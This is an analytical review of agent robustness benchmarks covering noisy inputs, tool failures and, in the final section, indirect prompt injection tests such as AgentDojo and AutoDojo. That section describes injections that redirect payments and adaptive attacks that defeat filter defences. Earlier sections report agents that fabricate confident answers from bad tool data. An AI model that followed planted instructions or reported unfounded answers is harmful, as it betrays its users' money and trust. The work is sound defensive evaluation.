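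The breakdowns by type of noise look less reliable than the totals. Each airline score covers a quarter of the airline tasks, which is 12 tasks and 48 runs. Each of the 16 models listed for those tasks has exactly the same score with boundary probing as in its clean runs. That many exact ties would be very unlikely in separate runs, so the published figures probably repeat the clean results. On the delivery tasks, o3 has a clean score of 39.0% in the comparison with user noise and 53.7% in the comparison with tool noise. It scores 56% when the customer adds redundant information, so noise appears to raise its score by 17 points from the lower baseline but only about 2 from the higher one.

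Wang and colleagues also looked for when in a run noise takes effect. They sampled 50 runs across six scenarios and measured the model's entropy at each step, which is near zero when one continuation has almost all the probability and high when many are about equally likely. In clean runs, entropy fell as the agent worked towards a solution. With user noise, it started very high, presumably because the agent had to work out what the customer wanted before planning anything. With tool noise, it became relatively high in the middle of the run and stayed high to the end. The researchers accept that these are correlations. A harder task could make the model both less certain and more likely to fail.

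### Is noise tuned against one agent fair to the others?

Wang and colleagues argue that noise that disrupts a very capable agent will also be hard for others, and that identical conditions make the comparison fair. Older work on language models gives reason to doubt this. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four datasets and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model. They repeated this with 18 adversaries.

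Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly all models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest adversary. However, the ranking of the other models changed with the choice of adversary, and scores fell disproportionately for models built on the same base as the adversary. The filter also kept too many questions on which human annotators disagreed. The equivalent problem in AgentNoiseBench would be noise that hurts the reference agent most and brings tasks closer to being unsolvable.

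The results for o3 don't fit the first half of that prediction. On τ²-Bench, o3 falls from 70% to 57% with tool noise, a relative loss of 19% compared with an average of 34%. With user noise, it falls only to 68%. In all four comparisons on τ²-Bench and VitaBench, it has the smallest or second-smallest relative loss in the main table. It does worse than most only on the search questions, where it loses 24%.

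This is mild evidence that the search didn't tune the noise to o3's particular weaknesses, perhaps because a prompt that describes how to write noise is too general to exploit one model's quirks. But Wang and colleagues name o3 only as an example of the reference agent, so they may have used another model. Even if they used o3, its performance might have dropped less under noise tuned against a different model. To test this, researchers could repeat the search with a second reference agent and check whether the ranking changes, as Phang and colleagues did with their filters.

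Untuned perturbations can also cause large losses. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used fixed recipes for their perturbations and didn't optimise them against any agent. They split 620 science and maths problems into 3 to 13 dependent turns, then introduced one of 13 kinds of error, such as a changed unit, a bad citation or a misleading hint about method. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, lost an average of 9 points from errors in the problem statement, 22 from errors in the evidence and 51 from errors in the reasoning. Many of these errors are more serious than a customer's rambling, though, so the comparison can't show how much of AgentNoiseBench's loss comes from the search.

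### Early, middle or late

Wang and colleagues also divided runs into three stages and added noise to one stage at a time. For most models, noise in the middle stage did the most harm. They argue that this is when an agent commits to decisions based on the information it has gathered, including the noise. In their account, the agent is still uncertain early on and so acts cautiously, and late in the task it has few choices left.

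Lyu and colleagues ran a similar comparison and emphasise late errors instead. Their results, averaged over the eight models, show the loss of task accuracy in points:

| Error | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different terminology | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Changed units | 3.7 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Changed symbols | 5.6 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Missing condition | 22.4 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| Contradictory intermediate result | 44.4 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
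| Correlation taken for causation | 41.3 | 85.9 | 77.4 |
| Misleading hint about method | 30.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

Late errors do the most harm in five of the seven rows, though some of the margins are tiny, and middle errors do the most harm in the other two. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late error leaves less opportunity to check and correct it, which seems right for a problem whose last turns produce the answer. In customer service, the agent may already have changed the booking before the last turns. This difference between the tasks could explain both findings, but nobody has tested it directly.

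Early errors often persist even when the agent has time to fix them. In Lyu and colleagues' tasks, 82.9% of errors that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared lasted to the end. Of the failures caused by bad citations, 74% appeared only two or more turns later, when the agent used the affected information.

The timing of clarification also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a task that asks for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis" without naming one. Three models defaulted to JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, when the user wanted CSV, a plain table. When told this a tenth of the way through the task, they produced the right file from the start. When told halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five actions and start again. By nine tenths of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format.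 In another task, the user wanted budget figures in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to convert their existing work and sometimes scored lower than agents that never learned it.

### Building a perturbation in AgentPerturb

AgentNoiseBench rewrites the messages that an agent receives during a run, whereas AgentPerturb mostly changes what the agent is given at the start. This includes the request, the procedure, the carried-over context and the tool contract (the names, descriptions and arguments of the tools). Xu and colleagues make information in each of these four parts missing, redundant or incorrect, which gives 12 combinations. One of their tasks, from APEX-Agents, shows how they construct a perturbation.

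The agent has to calculate how much enterprise value an acquisition adds to the buyer. A company's value is often expressed as a multiple of its EBITDA, a measure of annual profit before interest, tax and similar deductions. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times EBITDA, and the buyer pays 4.5 times EBITDA for a target that earns $466 million. If the market values the target's earnings at the buyer's multiple, the added value is:

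(17.1 − 4.5) × $466 million = $5,871.6 million

1. **Selection.** A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the clean task and chooses a place to disturb and a way to disturb it. Here it is missing information in the carried-over context.
2. **Editing.** A model makes the change by following examples and rules for that combination. APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, so the model first invents a plausible one that includes a sketch of the plan. It then deletes the buyer's multiple of 17.1 from the sketch.
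3. **Grading.** The correct answer stays the same, but the grading now expects the agent to ask for the missing multiple. Only perturbations that remove information need this change.
4. **Verification.** The separate model described earlier checks that the change is fair, and also that the task still runs. Any failed check sends the edit back for another attempt.

In the perturbed run, the agent searched the company's slide deck only for the EBITDA figure. It dismissed as irrelevant an instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant, then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds. The multiple of 17.1 still appeared in two places in the deck.

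The example also leaves two parts of the design unclear. The grading rule requires the agent to ask for the multiple, so an agent that found it in the deck might get no credit. Xu and colleagues also don't say whether the clean runs include an intact version of the invented conversation. If the clean runs leave it out, the perturbed run differs from the clean one by a whole conversation as well as by the deletion.

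The incorrect information in AgentPerturb is fairly mild. The editing rules allow misspelled names, wrong capitalisation or an almost correct tool name, but forbid changing a number, a date or the right answer. A false record like the one with three suitcases would break those rules.

### Ten models, one run each

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each benchmark, all in the same scaffold. Each model attempted every task once in its clean form and once with each of the 12 perturbations, which gave 300 perturbed runs per model on each benchmark.

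| Model | APEX-Agents: clean, perturbed (loss) | Toolathlon: clean, perturbed (loss) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5, 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0, 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0, 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0, 28.3 (11.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0, 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0, 24.1 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0, 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0, 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0, 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0, 23.0 (28.1%) |
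| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0, 58.4 (14.1%) | 24.0, 16.4 (31.7%) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0, 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0, 8.3 (48.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0, 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0, 7.1 (40.8%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0, 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0, 7.1 (55.6%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0, 33.3 (40.5%) | 24.0, 18.7 (22.1%) |
| Average | 70.3, 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0, 18.4 (26.4%) |

Every model performed worse under noise on both benchmarks. The average relative losses, 21.8% and 26.4%, are close to AgentNoiseBench's 20.8%, probably by coincidence, since the models, tasks and noise differ so much.

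The clean scores are the less certain side of these comparisons. GLM-5.2's 16% on Toolathlon is four successes in 25 runs, and with one fewer, its loss under noise would be 41% instead of 56%. The selection of tasks also limits what the scores represent. The Toolathlon scores cover only tasks for which every run finished within the computing budget, which may exclude the longest and messiest ones. The APEX-Agents scores include partial credit and come from 25 tasks, compared with 480 in the published benchmark.

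In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tool-use tasks and compared pairs of fault-free runs. The two runs left the software in the same end state only 63.3% of the time. Kraishan then made a tool time out, disappear, rename an argument or return a false value. Only the disappearing tool clearly reduced agreement with a clean run, to 39.9%. The other three faults gave about 60%, close to the rate for two clean runs. Anyone who assumed that clean runs always agree would have mistaken this for serious damage.

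Since chance differences mostly cancel in an average, AgentPerturb's overall losses are more secure than the gaps between individual models, especially on Toolathlon.

### The cost of succeeding anyway

An agent can complete tasks despite noise and still become much more expensive to run. Xu and colleagues measured this for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, by counting the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in each run. Under perturbation, its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, and successes per million tokens across all runs fell by 44%.

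The median successful run cost almost the same as before, so a few very long runs account for the increase. Suppose ten clean runs use 100,000 tokens each. If noise pushes one of them to 830,000, the average rises by 73% and the median doesn't change. An operator would see normal costs on most days and an occasional very large bill. A limit on tokens per run might therefore save more money than making the agent more efficient overall.

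Successful runs used the most resources when tool contracts were incorrect. One of Xu and colleagues' cases shows how this happens, although the wrong information was in the carried-over plan, which named a directory and a search function that didn't exist. The plan also included advice to check the real tool descriptions, but the agent guessed at argument formats instead. It made its first working call at step 6, compared with step 2 for the same call in the clean run, and made more malformed calls later.

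Faults added fewer steps on average in Kraishan's tests than in AgentPerturb. A timeout or a false value added about half a step, a missing tool added 1.5 steps, and a renamed argument added 1.9. The reference solutions for these tasks typically take seven calls. But he stopped every run after 15 calls, which cuts short the long runs that dominate the average in AgentPerturb.

### Failing without a remark

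Xu and colleagues then read 30 pairs of runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on the perturbed one. In 27 of the failures, the agent never remarked that any value, conclusion or answer might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt, and in one, it stated a problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. The agent never raised the possibility that its instructions, context or tools had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

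The audit can't show how often the agent notices a problem, because it covers only failures and leaves out runs in which the agent noticed and recovered. Some of the 30 failures may also be due to chance, since no run was repeated. Only ten of them come from APEX-Agents, where this model's score fell by 41 points. Ten complete failures in 300 runs would explain about 3 of those points. Most of the loss presumably came from runs that earned less partial credit without failing outright, which the audit also left out.

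Studies that look at all runs find that agents notice faults more often. In Kraishan's tests, agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible false value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so part of the 58.8% is a general tendency to report problems. Agents still let about four in ten false values pass without comment. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6–26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident, made-up answer, typically because the agent had accepted bad data when it first appeared.

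It isn't clear that noticing more faults would help agents recover much more often. Kraishan's agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of the runs where they didn't. These figures combine different types of fault. When fault type is held constant, noticing is associated with better recovery, but the association weakens after adjusting for the model. Kraishan also added a prompt line telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result. They caught 59.6% of false values with the line and 60.6% without it.

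The entropy measurements in AgentNoiseBench suggest that models become less certain after bad tool data, so a model's probabilities may show a problem that its text does not. Another option is therefore for a scaffold with access to those probabilities to request a second lookup when entropy rises. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether this would catch errors early enough to matter.

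## Robustness as recovery from tool and interface failures

Noticing a fault helps only if the agent then responds correctly, and the correct response depends on the fault. If a service is briefly overloaded, the agent should call it again. If the service has shut down, the agent should switch to another tool that does the same job or, if none exists, stop and tell the user. In a recovery test, researchers introduce a specific fault at a specific step, so they know the correct response in advance and can check whether the agent chose it.

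### The case against random faults

Many benchmarks make tools fail at random. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects each tool call with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3. In ResiliBench, by Ao and colleagues, tools succeed 80% of the time by default. *ReliabilityBench* injects timeouts and rate limits at a set rate.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) objects to random faults for two reasons. First, researchers who haven't worked out every valid route through a task can't tell whether an agent replanned or happened to pick a tool that worked. Second, if the faults occur in different places for different agents, the agents face different problems, so it isn't fair to compare how efficiently they recover.

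Random faults are a reasonable way to estimate the average loss at a realistic failure rate, but they reveal little about how an agent deals with them. Suppose a task takes ten calls and each call independently fails with a probability of 0.1. About 35% of runs will contain no failure. In the rest, an agent that blindly repeats any failed call will almost always get past the failure, because three attempts in a row all fail only once in a thousand times. This agent would score well without diagnosing anything, but it would also keep calling a tool that no longer exists.

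*Bench2Robust* (2026) extends existing benchmarks with episodes in which the agent must retry, switch to an equivalent tool, or recognise that it has no way left to complete the task. Tool failures lowered the score in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points.

### How ToolMaze works

ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, has 270 simulated tools, modelled on real services, that do things like fetch the weather or book a flight. The researchers build each task backwards, from the tool calls to the user's request. A language model first assembles a directed acyclic graph, a loop-free set of tool calls with arrows showing which calls need the output of which others. Software lists every valid route through the graph, and then a model writes the request. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the researchers keep the task only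 if the reconstructed graph matches the original.

There are 100 tasks at each of four levels:

| Level | Structure | Average number of calls | Valid routes per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | One fixed chain of tools | 5.3 | 1 |
| Single substitute | One step can be done by a different tool or a short sequence of tools | 5.8 | 2 |
| Alternative chains | One sequence of tools can replace another | 6.7 | 2 |
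| Multi-branch | Several such choices in one task | 11.0 | 6 |

An explicit failure returns an error code, while an implicit failure returns a well-formed result with false contents. Either type can be transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent, affecting every call to that tool. Each of the 400 tasks has five versions, a clean one and one for each of these four kinds of failure.

A language model writes the false results for the implicit failures. It is instructed to write errors that common sense or basic logic can expose without any outside check, such as a negative price, Tokyo's weather when the agent asked for Beijing's, or a confirmed booking with no booking number. These should be much easier to catch than the false first-class ticket in AgentNoiseBench, which looked entirely normal.

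The fault also depends on which tool the agent calls first. If two tools can do the same step, the first one called fails and the other works, so the agent can't avoid the fault by a lucky first pick.

### One task, four failures

In one linear task, later steps depend on a tool called convert_datetime. Zhu and colleagues show one agent that handles each failure correctly and one that doesn't.

| Failure | What the tool returns | Successful agent | Failed agent |
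| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit, transient | An error, then the right result | Calls it again and finishes | Gives up on the tool after one call and leaves later steps undone |
| Explicit, permanent | An error every time | Stops | Goes on to call later tools |
| Implicit, transient | A corrupted result, then the right one | Notices and calls it again | Accepts the corrupted result and uses it in later steps |
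| Implicit, permanent | A corrupted result every time | Concludes that the tool is unusable and stops | Recognises the corruption but calls a later tool anyway |

If the failure is permanent, the agent can pass this task only by stopping, because a linear task has no other route. If a task has another route, the agent should take it. In one smart-home task, the tool that controls the lights fails permanently, but a substitute is available. The successful agent switched to the substitute and completed the remaining steps, while the failed agent neither retried nor switched.

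### Measuring recovery and its cost

Besides the success rate, Zhu and colleagues report a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = runs with a valid recovery / runs in which the agent met the fault

A valid recovery is a retry that clears a transient fault, a switch to another valid route, or a correct decision to stop. An agent can recover from the fault and still fail the task later.

They also calculate a recovery cost for each run in which the agent met the fault:

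Cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed / calls used) × success

Calls are counted from the first faulty response, and success is either 1 or 0. If the shortest recovery takes four calls and the agent recovers in five, the cost is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. A failed run has a cost of 1.

The average cost covers all runs, and a run that never reaches the fault counts as 0, so weak agents that fail early score better on cost than they should. On tasks with a single substitute, the published rates imply that Qwen3.5-35B reached the fault in about 60 of 100 runs, compared with about 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhu and colleagues include cost in their overall score, which helps explain why Qwen3.5-35B outranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt (31.6 against 27.4) despite completing fewer tasks (22% against 33%). The success and recovery rates are more informative than the overall score.

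### Results by type of failure

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with a standard prompt and with a failure-aware prompt that warns about faulty tools. The table gives percentage success rates for six of the models, with the standard prompt before the arrow and the failure-aware prompt after it.

| Model | Clean | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
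| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.0 → 25.25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 60.0 → 66.25 | 32.5 → 37.0 | 8.0 → 14.75 | 8.5 → 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 68.0 → 71.25 | 34.75 → 46.75 | 12.0 → 25.5 | 9.75 → 19.75 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 → 44.25 | 22.75 → 25.25 | 9.5 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9.0 |
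| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.25 → 48.75 | 18.75 → 24.0 | 3.25 → 9.5 | 2.25 → 6.0 |

Implicit failures did by far the most damage. Even with the warning, the average recovery rate for them was 37 percentage points lower than for explicit failures. Among the open-weight models, recovery improved less with size than clean success did.

Explicit transient failures, which a single retry would have fixed, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 28 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by less than two. On linear tasks, Claude's score fell from 87% to 36%. This weakness may matter less in deployment, because many scaffolds already retry failed calls. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance for the model. But a handler triggered only by errors won't respond when a tool returns a well-formed but false result.

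The scores for permanent failures combine two skills, using a substitute and knowing when to stop. With the standard prompt and an explicit permanent failure, Claude succeeded on 55% of the tasks with a single substitute but only 6% of the linear tasks, where it had to stop. None of the nine models exceeded 9% on the linear tasks. The standard prompt probably contributed to this, since it includes an instruction to complete every sub-task but none about stopping. An agent that completed the steps it still could and reported the broken one would fail these tasks, although some users would prefer that behavior.

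### What a warning changes

The failure-aware prompt says that tools may fail or return unexpected data and that other combinations of tools may work. It tells the agent to check that results are coherent, and to stop and report the problem if a step is impossible. It mentions retrying only in a sample final message.

Zhu and colleagues call replanning a bottleneck "unaddressed by model scaling or prompting" in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they call prompting a partial mitigation, and their data support this milder claim. Averaged over the four failures, the warning raised Claude's success rate from 21.9% to 42.0% and Gemini's from 26.4% to 46.3%, recovering 36% and 44% of their respective losses relative to clean runs. MiniMax-M2.7 recovered only 8% of its loss.

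The tasks on which Gemini improved depended on the type of failure. With explicit permanent failures, the whole improvement came from linear tasks, where success rose from 9% to 60%. On the other three levels combined, Gemini succeeded 111 times out of 300 before the warning prompt was added and 110 times after. So the prompt got Gemini to stop when it should, but didn't make it better at finding another route. With implicit transient failures, linear tasks account for only about a quarter of the rise in success from 6.75% to 43.25%. Gemini could evidently already recognise much of the bad data, but mostly didn't act on it until the prompt told it to check.

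This seems to conflict with Kraishan's result, where an instruction to check every result made no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. However, both the models and the faults differ. ToolMaze's false values are meant to be obvious, while Kraishan's were plausible, and telling an agent to check results can't help if nothing looks wrong.

ToolMaze can't show whether the warning hurts performance when nothing is wrong, because Zhu and colleagues used the standard prompt for all clean runs. A warned agent might repeat calls that worked or abandon tasks in which nothing had failed. They ran the clean tasks twice, and the two sets of scores differ by up to 3.5 points, so some of the smaller gains in the table may be due to chance.

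*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks with five kinds of problem: an outdated tool description, arguments garbled on their way to the tool, a crash or timeout, a changed output format, and conflicting sources. Human reviewers and an automatic check confirmed that each task could still be solved. The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. Tasks with garbled arguments were the hardest, with an average success rate of about 26%, and those with changed output formats were the easiest, at 58%.

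On 200 of these tasks, Tian and colleagues gave five models a second chance after each failure. Telling the model what was wrong with its tools raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Giving it ten more rounds without this information added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. They conclude that agents mainly lack a diagnosis, and that many can recover with one. A deployed agent rarely gets such a hint, though, because someone would already need to know that the run had failed and why.

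In the same data, agents retried the same tool after the first failed call in 44–76% of runs, depending on the model, but models that retried more weren't clearly more accurate. Nearly half of all failures came from agents that kept calling tools without making progress.

### Finding where a failure begins

A wrong final answer doesn't show which decision went wrong first. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) therefore divides a tool call into choosing the tool, understanding its description, filling in the arguments, and interpreting the result. If an agent supplies the wrong arguments because it chose the wrong tool, the software records the arguments as the symptom and the choice of tool as the source. It assigns these labels using fixed rules rather than a language model judge.

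Seven models averaged 97.9% on clean tasks. Their average fell to 91.8% with changed tool names and descriptions, 77.3% with changed user requests, 68.8% with runtime problems such as timeouts, and 45.5% with altered tool results.

The benchmark's 15,456 instances come from only 48 tasks. Each of the seven models faced 14 types of perturbation at three strengths on every task, which makes 2,016 perturbed runs per model, plus 192 clean ones.

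The hardest type removed information from the tool's results, and models succeeded only 14.2% of the time. A human annotator judged that at least part of the answer was still recoverable in all 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that impossible tasks don't explain the failures, but this is hard to accept for the heavy versions, since the models together solved only one of the 48. Without this type, the average for altered results would rise to about 56%, still the lowest of the four groups.

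Two small experiments with GPT-5.4-mini suggest that locating the source of a failure is useful. When tool names were altered, most failures began with the choice of tool, and adding readable names raised the model's score from 21 to 30 out of 30. When requests were altered, many wrong arguments also resulted from choosing the wrong tool. As expected from this diagnosis, telling the model to reason carefully about arguments left its score at 21 out of 30.

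Zheng and colleagues also combined perturbations in five pairs. At medium strength, success averaged 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the more harmful member of each pair alone. At heavy strength, the figures were 20.0% and 29.2%. They call this a negative interaction, but two independent perturbations would also do more damage together than either does alone. If the effects were independent, multiplying the averages gives a rough prediction of 56% success at medium strength and 22% at heavy strength. The medium pairs therefore did more damage than independence predicts, while the heavy pairs did about as much.

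ToolRobustBench's tasks are all single-step. The agent makes one call and at most interprets one response, so it never has to retry, find another approach or deal with the consequences of an earlier mistake. The benchmark can help a developer find a weak point in how an agent uses a tool, but it can't replace ToolMaze as a test of recovery.

### Bad plans, changed tools and cluttered screens

Ao and colleagues vary the workflow instructions in ResiliBench. They calculate the plan with the highest expected chance of success given the tools' failure rates, then introduce errors such as missing or misordered steps. Seven models averaged 62.1% with the best plan and 51.4% with only the basic task information. The average with flawed plans was 54.3%, slightly better than with no plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of the drop from the best plan to flawed plans, falling from 60.1% to 20.0%.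 If the averages cover the same seven models, the other six lost only about 2.5 points on average.

In long sessions, an agent may also form habits. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gives agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which works at a time. The working group changes without notice, and calls to the others return a bare failure message. As a control, Ye continues each session without the change, to separate the effect of the change from that of a longer session.

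When the working group changed to one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns, compared with 98% in the control. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 66% compared with 94%, MiMo-V2.5 60% compared with 100%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 39% compared with 80%. GPT-5.5 did well largely because it called several groups in the same turn, which protects against failures but takes more calls.

Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had worked last and to switch after a failure. Ye measured the chance that calls drawn at random, one from each period after a change, all go to the working group. For GPT-5.5, this chance was 0.14 without the instruction and 0.86 with it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 0.38 to 0.74, but the two weaker models hardly improved. ToolMaze's warning also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude far more than MiniMax. Prompting may work mainly for models that can already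 recover but don't do so by default, although Ye tested only four models.

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. It adds nine everyday disturbances to each of the 369 desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, for 3,321 tasks in total. The best existing agent tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, succeeded on 24.2% of clean tasks. Its success rate fell to 10.3% with pop-ups, 10.5% with login checks and 11.7% with a changed screen resolution, but stayed at about 22–23% with subtitles or stray marks on the screen. Agents clicked in the wrong place or on pop-ups that weren't in the way. After an accidental click, they often mistook its effects for the result of their own last action.

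The general-purpose models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old and succeeded on at most 11% of the clean tasks, so their scores could not fall much. Some login checks also require a password that the agent doesn't know. Sun and colleagues grade only whether the computer ends up in the right state, so an agent that stops at such a screen and reports the problem gets no credit.

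## Robustness against deliberate attack

Average performance under noise or faults is informative when nobody chooses the input. If an agent mishandles one product review in a thousand, a noise benchmark would show a loss of 0.1%, which most shops would accept. But an attacker who finds a review that triggers the failure can post it under every product, so the failure is no longer rare. An attacker can also keep adjusting the input to the agent under attack. Even AgentNoiseBench, which tunes its noise to harm a reference agent, doesn't do this for each agent it tests.

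Attackers can also try many times. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, about 99% of attackers would succeed within a hundred attempts. Instead, over a third of targets withstood all hundred, so some must be much harder than others, and Narisetty and colleagues overstate the trend when they describe it as climbing toward certainty. Still, an operator who knew only the single-attempt rate would badly underestimate a persistent attacker.

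These figures are for instructions planted in material that the agent reads, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is still the most common benchmark for this attack. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. Each environment has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal. The bank's 16 tasks and nine goals make 144 cases. The original set has 97 user tasks and 629 cases in total.

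In one of the bank's cases, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that is stored in a file. The attacker can write in that file and wants the money to go to another account. One check determines whether the agent completed the user's task, and a separate check determines whether it carried out the attacker's goal. This gives three measures:

- Utility without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
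- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is reached.

The last two don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can do both jobs or neither.

A defence can look good on one or two of these measures and still be useless, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called ProtectAI on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the filter cut the attack success rate from 51.1% to 8.2%, but it also cut utility without attack from 46.7% to 1.7%, which is one task out of 60.

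Comparing both attack success and utility without attack isn't enough either. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested the filter PromptGuard 2 on AgentDojo with Google's open model Gemma-4-12B. Attack success fell from 39.5% to 16.1%, and utility without attack stayed at 84.5%, but utility under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%. The filter replaces the entire tool result when it flags one, including information the user's task needs, so it stopped many hijackings by making the task fail.

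### Why fixed attacks flatter defences

AgentDojo's attacks predate most of today's defences. A low attack success rate on this static test may therefore show only that a defence recognises some well-known text, which is much easier than resisting an attacker who rewrites the text until it works. The rate may also be low because the model already resists the attacks without the defence. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence added to that model would appear to work.

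Researchers in image recognition found that many defences that had resisted fixed attacks failed against attacks adapted to them. Years later, according to Narisetty and colleagues, Milad Nasr and colleagues found the same for language models. Nasr's team adapted attacks to twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

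Real attacks are an easy test unless someone adapts them to the target agent. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 32,187 of their test cases from injections they found on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The attacks succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. When a program revised them using feedback from the target agent, the average success rate across agents was 78.79%, and the highest was 95.41%. The unchanged attacks are closer to what browser agents face today, while the revised ones are closer to what they would face from a determined attacker. The higher rates also reflect multiple attempts per task, because the program keeps revising an attack until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

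### AutoDojo's adaptive attacks

The attacker in AutoDojo has a harder job, because the same injection has to work on many users. A language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments) writes an injection for a given attacker goal, without being told which defence is in place. AutoDojo then runs the defended agent on the user tasks that lead the agent to read the injection, and tells the model only how many runs the injection hijacked. The model compares this score with those of earlier attempts and writes a new version, for six rounds.

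Ma and colleagues tested ten defences of three types. Some add warnings or markers around tool results, some delete suspicious text, and some restrict what the agent may do. The table shows percentages for GPT-4o-mini on 389 cases from AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel environments.

| Defence | Type | Utility without attack | Static: attack success (utility) | Adaptive: attack success (utility) |
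| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 66.7 | 58.6 (42.4) | 52.4 (41.4) |
| Reminder | Warning | 68.4 | 39.3 (46.8) | 40.4 (42.9) |
| Spotlighting | Warning | 59.6 | 51.7 (43.4) | 46.8 (42.4) |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2 | 54.2 (37.3) | 49.4 (42.4) |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9 | 0.0 (30.6) | 28.0 (34.4) |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4 | 7.2 (30.3) | 15.4 (45.0) |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9 | 12.6 (53.2) | 33.4 (45.8) |
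| Progent | Restriction | 63.2 | 8.2 (47.6) | 7.7 (45.8) |
| DRIFT | Restriction | 49.1 | 2.6 (44.7) | 6.4 (42.4) |
| CaMeL | Restriction | 26.3 | 0.0 (24.2) | 0.0 (24.9) |
| ROPE | Restriction | 59.6 | 6.4 (45.5) | 4.4 (49.6) |

PIGuard blocked the static attack every time but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than twice as often as the static attack against DataFilter and ProtectAI. The four restrictive defences resisted adaptive attacks much better. CaMeL plans the task from the user's request alone and checks where the arguments of each tool call came from. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 26.3% of tasks when there was no attack.

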